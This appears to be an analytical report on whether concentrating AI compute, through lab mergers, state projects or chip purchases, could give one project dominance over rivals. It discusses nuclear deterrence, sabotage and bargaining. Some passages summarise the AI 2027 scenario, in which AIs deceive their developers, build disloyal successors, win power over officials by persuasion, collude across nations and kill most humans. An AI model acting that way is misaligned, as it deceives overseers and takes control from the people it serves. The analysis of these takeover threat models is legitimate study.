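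Compute share matters more when copying is very successful, because projects with the same algorithms and models differ mainly in their chips. It also matters more as research speeds up, because the rival falls further behind during each month it spends copying. If a rival needs three months to train a model that uses a copied idea, a leader with a research speed multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in that time as it would make unaided in four and a half months. With a multiplier of 25, the leader makes more than six years' worth.

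By then the leader may have stopped selling its best AI, so its rivals would have only older ones to distil. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research from January 2027. In July, the other American companies release AIs that only approach what OpenBrain had in January.

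## What a government gains by merging its national labs

A government can raise a project's share of the world's AI compute by consolidation, which means bringing several laboratories' compute and staff under one project. This is much faster than having the project buy its own chips, because its rivals are buying chips too. In AI 2027, consolidation takes OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50% without any extra chips being made. It is the only way anyone in the story reaches half of the world's compute before superintelligence arrives.

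### The American merger

In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors if America's lead comes under threat. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defence. AI 2027 says in a footnote that this would be a legal and political nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, though the government might buy them off.

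The government goes through with it only in the more hopeful of the two endings. By November, OpenBrain has shut down Agent-4, which was deceiving its developers, and replaced it with a more transparent AI called Safer-1. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times as fast, compared with the 70 times that Agent-4 could reach. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President negotiates with the other companies, whose leaders accept a "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the merged project. He then uses the act to shut down the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

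American companies have 70% of the world's compute at this point. It divides as follows:

- 20 points that OpenBrain already had
- 30 points that it gets from the trailing companies
- 20 points that stay where they are, because the chips are in small clusters, do critical work, or would be too hard to gather and secure

The 30 percentage points are consistent with the story's chip forecast. Dean expected Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta together to use 42–45% of the world's compute for AGI work at the end of 2027, so OpenBrain would need roughly 70% of that compute.

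The merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute. Switching to a safer AI had cut its research multiplier from 70 to 20, making research 3.5 times slower, so the extra compute wouldn't make up for the loss even if research speed rose in proportion to compute.

Merging the labs doesn't change America's total compute, so it helps against China only to the extent that one project can achieve more with that compute than six could by dividing it.

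### The Chinese merger

China's government starts merging its companies more than a year earlier, mainly by directing where new chips go. In mid-2026 it orders the companies to share information and begins building a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group that DeepCent leads soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute. China has 12% of the world total at this point, so the group has about 6%. The rest of China's compute runs things like recommendation algorithms or is scattered among small sites.

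Over 80% of new chips go to Tianwan. A simple formula gives the share of national compute that a government can concentrate in this way:

share at the new site = fraction of new chips sent there × (1 − 1/growth in the national stock)

If the stock of chips doubles and 80% of the new chips go to the site, the site will have 40% of the country's compute, the story's figure for February 2027.

According to the story's main text, "almost all" of China's compute is working for DeepCent by August, but the footnote gives the share as 75% (60% at Tianwan and 15% elsewhere), or 7.5% of the world's compute. The merged OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in December is therefore a comparison between the American compute that one project can use and all the compute in China. The advantage is larger if only the compute DeepCent uses is counted.

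| DeepCent's compute | Share of the world | Merged OpenBrain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All of China's 10% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| Three-quarters of China's 10% | 7.5% | 6.7 to 1 |
| The same, if DeepCent also gets every new Chinese chip from August to December | 8.1% | 6.2 to 1 |
| Three-quarters of the 13% in Dean's supplement | 9.8% | 5.1 to 1 |

The third row assumes that China's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean expected for the world. The story's chip count also points to the middle of the range. There are 5 million H100e at Tianwan in the story, which implies 6.25 million for DeepCent. That is about 8% of the roughly 75 million that Dean's forecast implies for the world in August, and it would make the advantage about 6 to 1. The stated advantage of 5 to 1 is right only if China has the larger share given in the supplement.

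### The same sum with measured shares

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's running AI compute, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. A merged American project would have had 35–45%. That is a smaller share than in AI 2027 but a bigger gain for the leader, since OpenAI alone had only 10–15% and would have ended up with a little over three times as much compute.

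To reach 50%, the government would also have needed 5–15 percentage points from cloud compute. The chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres would be the easiest to convert, because they already run those models. Epoch estimates that these chips make up to 5% of the world's compute.

Taking the rest of Google's and Meta's chips could add as much as 18 percentage points, since the two companies own about a third of the world's compute and their laboratories use 15%. The actual gain would be smaller because Anthropic already rents some of Google's chips. If the government took all the compute of the five largest American owners, the project would hold about 71% of the world's compute, or 26 to 36 points more than the laboratories use.

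Advertisers, biologists and others also use these chips, and some of the chips are in other countries, whose governments might object. It is therefore reasonable for AI 2027 to leave out 20 percentage points. A government that wanted half of the world's compute in 2025 would have had to interrupt some of these users' work.

If the five laboratories' joint share grows as Dean forecast, they will have more than 60% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and the government could reach 50% without drawing on the rest of the cloud.

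### Pooling chips and buying them

A state project can also buy chips. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 how large a training run an American "Manhattan Project" for AI could carry out by the end of 2027. It assumed that the government would consolidate private compute and spend about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Today that would be about $122 billion a year for the Manhattan Project's share and $244 billion for Apollo's. Epoch also assumed ample political support, to focus on the physical limits.

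It calculated the size of the run in two ways. The first starts from three years of spending at Apollo's level:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2×10²⁹ operations

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware, and the bracket accounts for chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. A dollar buys 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 40% of the chips' rated speed. The final 2 accounts for chips working twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

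The second method starts from Epoch's estimate of 27 million H100e, which extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers. That many chips would allow a training run of around 3×10²⁹ operations. Epoch's headline figure of 2×10²⁹ lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time.

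Electricity didn't look like an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

Most of the gain in this estimate comes from pooling. The second calculation includes no extra money and only puts the chips that American companies were going to buy under one organisation. Epoch thinks pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. At the fourfold yearly growth it had observed, compute would take 12 to 14 months to increase that much.

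The full project would be about two years ahead of schedule, partly because it would use all its chips for one run. That would leave none for experiments for 100 days, which few real laboratories would accept, judging by their spending records. Epoch also warns that preparatory runs take time however many chips a project has, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips.

The spending assumption is now out of date. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, which is 3% of America's national income and about four times Apollo's share. A government that spent the same share as Apollo would add only a quarter to what companies already spend, and because chips are in short supply, part of the money would just raise prices. The 27 million H100e no longer looks extraordinary either, since Dean expected the leading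 company alone to have around 20 million at the end of 2027.

Redirecting new chips, as China does in the story, falls between pooling and buying. If America's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's has recently, and the government sends 80% of new chips to one project, the project will have 49% of the national total after a year, even if it starts with nothing. Nobody has to give up a working data centre, although other companies' computing power grows much more slowly. A government that can wait a year may therefore not need to seize any, but in a three-month crisis only the chips already running will help.

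### What a merger costs

AI 2027 allows about a month for the American merger and a year for China's. The American merger begins in November and gives OpenBrain its advantage by December. Chinese companies start sharing ideas in mid-2026, share models and divide up tasks by the end of the year, and finish bringing their best researchers together in 2027.

The real Manhattan Project was even slower. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for an initial $6,000 for his research. His colleague Leo Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner tells this history in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, even though he argues for a state project.

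Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Suppose a merger stops all progress for three months and then leaves the project with 2.5 times the compute. If *k* is the resulting gain in speed, 2.5^*a*, the project catches up with where it would have been without the merger after

pause × *k* / (*k* − 1)

| *a* | Research speed after the merger | Time to break even |
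|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 1.9 times | 6 months |

The assumption of a complete stop is pessimistic, since OpenBrain could keep using its own chips while engineers connected the others. But the table shows why a merger late in a short race may not help in time.

Merging the labs could make them more or less secure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also attract heavier attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

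Spies already inside the laboratories are a further risk. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a programme, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a hasty merger could give each spy access to all the laboratories' secrets.

Concentration also makes sabotage more effective. In AI 2027, gathering DeepCent's chips at one site improves security but creates a single point of failure, so DeepCent has to work more cautiously. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them have slowed China's progress by 40%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, that slowdown is equivalent to losing almost two-thirds of the chips. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how poor security could cancel most of the benefit of a merger.

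A government could afford the lost revenue more easily than a company could. A budget like the Apollo program's would be more than two and a half times what OpenAI and Anthropic were spending on compute in 2026, so it could cover that spending even if neither company sold anything.

The customers would be harder to replace. They used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and many have built their work around these models. If the merged project had 40% of the world's compute and kept using half of it to serve customers, it would have 20% of the world's compute left for research. Forethought suggests that other companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, but those companies would still need chips.

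A merged project may also make fewer independent bets on research. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of backing an unpopular idea that turns out to work. If they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one backs it, compared with 20% for a single laboratory with one research plan. The real difference is probably smaller, because laboratories hire each other's staff and follow the same research trends, and a merged project could keep several competing teams. Merging would also stop the five groups from repeating the same experiments in secret, and the project could use all their unpublished ideas. Nobody has measured whether these benefits outweigh the loss of independent bets.

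The rival's response could remove the gain altogether. If the largest Chinese company had 2% of the world's compute, OpenBrain's 20% would give it a tenfold advantage before any merger. If both countries then merged their laboratories as in AI 2027, the American project would have 50% and the Chinese project 7.5%, an advantage of 6.7 to 1, so America would have done worse by starting a round of mergers. America's merger multiplies its leading project's compute by 2.5, and China's multiplies its own by more than that unless the largest Chinese company already has at least 3% of the world's compute. America's advantage therefore grows only if that company has more than 3%. In AI 2027 China merges first, so America has less to lose by following.

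China could also respond with force. In AI 2027, its leaders fear that the merged OpenBrain will build an insurmountable lead, and they consider going to war if they can't get both sides to slow down. They were already preparing to invade Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. An invasion would stop America from buying or redirecting new chips, though the project would keep the chips it had already pooled.

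### Whether to merge at all

Aschenbrenner's main argument in Situational Awareness concerns who controls superintelligence and has little to do with the number of chips. He thinks superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that an American company's chief executive could use it to overthrow the government. Armed forces already have a chain of command, and courts and laws have long checked their power. He writes that AI laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also doubts that a private company could keep its models from Chinese spies without vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres.

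He imagines a joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the government, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. The arrangement would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and he doesn't expect soldiers to take over the laboratories. Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would contribute researchers and parts of the chip supply chain. With a clear lead, the project could slow down to deal with safety problems. Competing companies would find that difficult because each would fear being overtaken.

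Forethought agrees that a longer lead would give the United States more time to pause. But it isn't sure a merger would lengthen the lead, since China might speed up and bureaucracy might slow the project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power. Competing laboratories can expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best AI to itself, and a small group could more easily give that AI secret loyalties.

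Both sides fear a coup but disagree about who would attempt it. Aschenbrenner relies on the state's institutions to restrain the people who control the AI. Forethought doubts that those institutions would still work once the project became so powerful. AI 2027 tries to solve this with a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, who can all read one another's conversations with the AI. This protects the members from each other but does much less to protect anyone outside the committee.

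Aschenbrenner and Forethought also disagree about whether a merger is inevitable. Aschenbrenner expected a government project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. Forethought replies that defence contracts would give the government plenty of influence over separate companies, and that the market can support more than one project if revenue is at least twice the cost of developing the AI. One reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defended Aschenbrenner by comparing huge training clusters to uranium enrichment. The reader thought that both are difficult steps a government can monitor, and that electricity, aircraft and the internet had no such step.

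Forethought would rather limit the leader's advantage by regulation. One rule it suggests would require the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective training compute grows twelvefold a year, that would keep rivals within about 11 months of the leader. This would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely without a merger, but the government would have to enforce the rule against the most powerful company in the country.

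### What governments had done by December 2026

American presidents have used the Defense Production Act for much more than weapons. Trump's first administration used it to have General Motors make ventilators, and Epoch AI counts over 100 uses during the pandemic. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticises the act as a general-purpose tool that lets presidents subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider definition of national defence. In June 2026 Trump invoked it again for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

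The government has also applied the act to AI companies, though to obtain information rather than their chips. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports that the Biden administration used it to make developers share their safety test results.

In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy reportedly discussed using the act more aggressively, to make the board take him back. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* cites a Washington Post report on the discussions. The law doesn't let a president choose a company's managers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. But one official told The Washington Post that the government could force Nvidia to shift production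 to military projects, which would hurt its profits. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

If the report is accurate, officials saw the act as a way to pressure an AI chip company, much as the White House does in AI 2027. Directing Nvidia's production would also be the natural way to send new chips to a chosen project. Closing five companies' AI projects and transferring their data centres is a much bigger step, and even in the story it is legally possible only because the companies agree not to sue.

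Other proposals would give the government part of the companies without combining them. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Owning shares in all three competing laboratories would put the government in a better position to arrange a merger. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control, while Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own.

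The government and the companies agreed to something much weaker. On 29 September 2026 the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider independent audits, a government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies could afford to follow the rules.

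These proposals would restrain several separate laboratories, which is closer to Forethought's approach than to Aschenbrenner's. A mandatory pause would slow every American company's use of AI to improve AI, but it wouldn't raise any project's share of compute.

China's laboratories also looked separate in 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were releasing rival models, and Z.ai and MiniMax were reporting to stock-market investors. AI 2027, by contrast, has China's laboratories sharing research by the middle of that year, with almost half of the country's compute under one project. The public evidence doesn't rule out a secret state programme, but it makes it unlikely that a merger on that scale has happened so far. As long as China's compute stays divided, a merger of American laboratories would absorb all of the leading American company's nearest rivals.

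## From a research lead to power over rivals

A merged American project with half of the world's AI compute would still face a Chinese government with nuclear weapons. To dominate that government, the project would have to remove China's ability to strike back, outproduce China so heavily that resistance was hopeless, or gain control of the people who decide whether to resist. These routes require very different amounts of compute.

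### Disabling a nuclear deterrent

A country deters attack as long as enough of its nuclear weapons would survive one to devastate the attacker. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe three ways an attacker could prevent this retaliation: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot the missiles down in flight. They think AI would help with all three, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation.

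Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. AI is well suited to finding these trucks in satellite images, but the defender can hang netting over roads and build dummy trucks without advanced AI.

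Because a few surviving weapons are enough for a terrible retaliation, the attacker has to find nearly everything:

chance of finding all the weapons = (chance of finding each one)^(number to find)

Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and the attacker has a 1% chance of missing each. Suppose also that this chance falls in proportion to the attacker's compute.

| Attacker's compute | Chance of missing each target | Chance of finding all 110 |
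|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1% | 33% |
| 2 times as much | 0.5% | 58% |
| 5 times as much | 0.2% | 80% |
| 100 times as much | 0.01% | 99% |

Even with five times the compute, the attacker has a one in five chance of leaving its rival able to retaliate. The example is invented, and it treats each search as independent. In reality, a new sensor might reveal every submarine, or a new decoy might hide them all. A breakthrough in detection could matter far more than a larger share of the world's chips.

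The attacker also couldn't safely test malware on a rival's command network, because a test could look like the start of a war. Hackers would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete knowledge. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone.

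Missile defence depends on industry as well as software. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but someone still has to build the interceptors, which often cost much more than decoys.

Specialists disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long placed more value on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that took the American view might act on a smaller lead. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues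 that a large enough lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance, and notes that military planners have long considered a strike that would cripple a rival's arsenal and end the war within hours.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion. That depends on whether the leader's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it was never good enough for a first strike. AI could create another period of vulnerability without anyone noticing, if it found missiles by analysing intelligence that the United States already collects. Filling an ocean with sensors would take longer, and rivals would see it happening.

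### Out-producing a rival

Wealth alone gives a country little power over a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy notes that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can't make North Korea give up anything it cares about deeply. He thinks the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war usually wins such disputes. A 5 to 1 advantage in compute looks small next to this 1,000 to 1 advantage in economic output, which didn't bring dominance.

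So to dominate, the leader would have to turn its output into weapons that defeat the deterrent. AI 2027 suggests a few thousand undersea drones that follow every enemy submarine, ready to attack together. In the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain stops to make its AI safer, the company starts by buying 10% of America's car factories, which could make 100,000 robots a month. It expects to reach a million a month by mid-2028. In the race ending, where OpenBrain doesn't stop, most of the new factories build more factories. Without outside trade, this robot economy would double in about a year.

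If both sides grow at the same rate, their relative output depends on how many factories they start with and who begins first:

output ratio = starting ratio × 2^(lead / doubling time)

If two rivals start with equal industries and output doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's output only 1.4 times its rival's. A tenfold advantage would require a lead of three years and four months. If output doubled every seven or eight weeks, a six-month lead would be enough for a tenfold advantage. But a rival that started with twice as many factories would cancel out a lead of one doubling time.

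Compute helps the leader design better robots and direct the people who build them. It can't replace steel or machine tools, so a project with a large share of the world's chips but little industry is badly placed to win this way.

### Gaining control of a government

Persuasion needs much less hardware, and it is the best reason to think that a small share of compute could be enough. In the race ending, OpenBrain never merges with its American competitors, and its last stated share of the world's compute is 20%. Its AI deceives its overseers and builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves the AI's goals instead of theirs. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders come to rely on Agent-5 for advice, and most talk to it for hours every day. It also arranges exchanges of favours between them. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always follow its recommendations, so it has gained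 their power without fighting them.

This influence would take very little compute. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Suppose 10,000 officials each had one copy working for them all the time. That would be 2.5% of the copies. If running copies takes 6% of the company's compute, as in Dean's budget for late 2027, the calculation is:

2.5% × 6% × 20% = 0.03% of the world's compute

The rest of OpenBrain's compute matters because it helped the company develop a better adviser than anyone else had. A small laboratory that built the same AI using an exceptional algorithm could have advised just as many officials with a tiny share of the world's chips, though it would still have needed to get those officials to listen.

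An AI could also gain power through an ally. American officials in the story worry more about a rogue AI working with a foreign enemy than about one acting alone. They compare such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, made allies of the Aztecs' rivals and destroyed the city with an army of mostly native soldiers. An AI in that position wouldn't need its own army, but it would need enough computers to run on and something to offer its hosts.

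Persuasion is easier in the story than it might otherwise be, because by the time Agent-5 makes its case, OpenBrain's oversight committee has already decided that its AI is probably safe, and China is only a few months behind. Competition could also weaken the effect. In the slowdown ending, the committee gives both main American parties the same AI help during the 2028 election, so neither has a better adviser. For persuasion, the lead that matters is over every other AI that could warn the officials or give them a second opinion.

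Physical force also remains a constraint for a while. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it holds back because people might still switch it off and they control the nuclear weapons. Capturing the American government also does not give it control of China's.

### Attacks before the lead matures

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could begin quietly and escalate to strikes on data centres. They also think that an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks, so a merger that raises a project's share of compute might also leave it less time to use that compute.

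A leading project has many weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. If a blockade froze the leader's stock of compute while its rival's kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world's recent rate, a 2 to 1 advantage would last about nine months and a 5 to 1 advantage about 20. China would probably need longer to catch up, because it also depends on imported chips and parts.

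Whether rivals would attack is less certain. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody has agreed how much improvement is too much. A company could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. The attacker would also risk a much larger war. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

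Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can name a specific danger, such as a huge number of AIs developing the next generation without human help. They think a vague threat can work too. The United States never specified exactly what would trigger a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, since the purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. They think America's effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel.

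Researchers at RAND raised a different objection. They argued that a project that stops in response to a threat loses the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a project that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would leave less for research.

The dispute is mostly about timing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the key assumption as the ability to detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. David Abecassis, a researcher at the institute, has argued that fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, sabotage has to begin well before the leader has automated its research.

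A larger share of compute might make the leader easier to stop. A project with half of the world's chips has huge sites that satellites can photograph, while one with 2% and much better algorithms may look like any other company. But the leader can also sabotage its rivals, as America does to DeepCent in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. China attacks OpenBrain too, but slows it less than America slows DeepCent, partly because OpenBrain has more compute. In the same scenario, the Pentagon also draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres but never uses them.

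### How the stronger side settles with the weaker one

In both of AI 2027's endings, the United States and China avoid war. The two countries' AIs reach a deal and commit themselves to it by designing a joint AI, Consensus-1, to replace them.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Last compute shares given | 20% against 10% | 50% against 10% |
| American AI | Secretly disloyal | Loyal to the American project |
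| Chinese AI | Secretly disloyal | Secretly disloyal |
| Terms | Consensus-1 serves both AIs' goals | America's AI gets most of the resources in space, China's AI gets the rest |
| Result in 2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans | A coup replaces China's government |

In the race ending, the American AI's 2 to 1 advantage in compute doesn't let it dominate the Chinese AI. The two compromise to avoid fighting each other, and together they dominate everybody else. The Chinese AI starts with about a tenth of the world's compute and ends up with a say in the future that no human government has.

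The 5 to 1 advantage gets the United States a better bargain. In February 2028 the American president chooses a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose", which might include crushing China militarily. By July his AI, Safer-4, is negotiating with its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2's goals don't include China's interests, and it will help overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few percent of the resources in space. The United States ends up controlling a world government under the United Nations name.

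That is dominance over the Chinese state, but it depends at least as much on the disloyalty of China's AI as on the difference in compute. A loyal DeepCent-2 would have had no reason to betray the government. The story also doesn't specify how much compute either side has by July 2028. And when OpenBrain first gained its fivefold compute advantage, the two countries' AIs were about equally capable, so the extra chips hadn't given it a more capable AI.

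War can be a bad choice even for a side that is sure to win. If fighting would destroy half of what the stronger side wants, it does better by conceding any share smaller than half. Dividing things in proportion to compute would give the stronger side 67% if it had a 2 to 1 lead and 83% if it had a 5 to 1 lead, compared with 50% after a war. AI 2027 doesn't give exact percentages for either deal, so these figures only illustrate why a powerful leader might still prefer to bargain. To impose its terms without conceding anything, the leader would need a way to win without its rival doing much damage.

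### How much time the leader has

Extra compute speeds up research but does little for the construction that follows. The leader has to complete both before its rivals stop it:

time needed = (years of unaided research / research speed multiplier) + building time

Suppose defeating a nuclear deterrent takes 20 years of weapons research at the pace of unaided humans, and then a year of building. A project with 10% of the world's compute does this research 25 times as fast, and its speed rises with the square root of its compute. It would finish the research and building in just under 22 months. The table gives the share of compute it would need if its rivals acted sooner or later than that.

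| Time before rivals stop the project | Time left for research | Share of the world's compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 6% |
| 21 months | 9 months | 11% |
| 18 months | 6 months | 26% |
| 16 months | 4 months | 58% |
| 15 months | 3 months | More than exists |

In this example, the inputs are invented and the rivals do nothing in the meantime to protect their weapons, but the pattern would be similar with other numbers. If rivals wait two years, a modest project can succeed. If they act after 15 months, all the chips in the world wouldn't be enough, and if they act within a year, the project can't finish building.

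Out-producing a rival takes the most construction, so it depends most on nobody interfering. A first strike could take less if AI could find the rival's hidden weapons using existing sensors, since the attacker already has missiles to use against them. Capturing a government takes almost no construction. It can also give a project more time, because its own country's police and regulators are no longer a threat and the army can protect its data centres from foreign attack. So a project with 20% of the world's compute, or much less, could be more dangerous to its own country than to a rival power with nuclear weapons.

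## A worked estimate for three projects

If one project's research runs 1.3 times as fast as its rival's, then after a year it has done what would take the rival 1.3 years. The rival needs another 0.3 years, or just over three and a half months, to get there. The same reasoning works for any speed ratio *k* and any number of years *t*:

clock-time lead = (*k* − 1) × *t*

This formula converts a share of compute into a lead, which can be compared with the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. The estimate below applies it to a single American laboratory, a merged American project and a Chinese national project. The shares come from published estimates, but the results are an illustration rather than a forecast because both thresholds come from a guess and nobody has a reliable value for *a*, the power that links compute to research speed.

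### The share that a given lead requires

To find the share, one starts from the lead and works backwards.

1. **Find the speed ratio.** A project that starts level and wants to be 0.3 years ahead after one year needs *k* = 1.3. To be three years ahead, it needs *k* = 4.
2. **Find the compute ratio.** This is *k*^(1/*a*). For *k* = 1.3 it comes to 1.3, 1.7 and 3.7 when *a* is 1, 0.5 and 0.2. For *k* = 4 it comes to 4, 16 and 1,024.
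3. **Find the share.** Against one rival, multiply the rival's share by the compute ratio *R*. Against everyone else combined, the share is *R*/(1 + *R*).

| Opponent | Lead after one year | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival with 5% | 0.3 years | 6.5% | 8.5% | 19% |
| One rival with 5% | 3 years | 20% | 80% | Impossible |
| One rival with 11% | 0.3 years | 14% | 19% | 41% |
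| One rival with 11% | 3 years | 44% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Everyone else combined | 0.3 years | 57% | 63% | 79% |
| Everyone else combined | 3 years | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

"Impossible" means that the leader would need more compute than its rival leaves for the rest of the world.

The value of *a* matters far more for the long lead than for the short one. When *a* falls from 1 to 0.2, the compute ratio for a 0.3-year lead roughly triples, while the ratio for a three-year lead grows 256-fold.

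The lead a project needs depends on how fast technology is advancing. Kokotajlo's figure of 0.3 years is for the fastest takeoff he considered, and his figure of three years is for the slowest. In early 2026, closed models led open-weight ones by four months, slightly more than 0.3 years, and that lead didn't give anyone dominance. So the 0.3-year rows could apply only after AI has made progress much faster than it was in 2026.

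### The three projects

The next table shows each project's lead over its nearest rival after one year. The short threshold of 0.3 years is 3.6 months.

| Project | Nearest rival | Compute ratio | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory, 15% | Google DeepMind, 14% | 1.1 | 5 weeks | Under 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Merged American project, 45% | Chinese national project, 5% | 9 | 8 years | 2 years | 6.6 months |
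| Same project in gigawatts, 42% | Chinese national project, 11% | 3.8 | 2.8 years | Just under a year | 3.7 months |
| Chinese national project, 5% | American laboratory, 15% | 0.33 | 2 years behind | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |
| Same project in gigawatts, 11% | American laboratory, 14% | 0.8 | 3 months behind | 7 weeks behind | 3 weeks behind |

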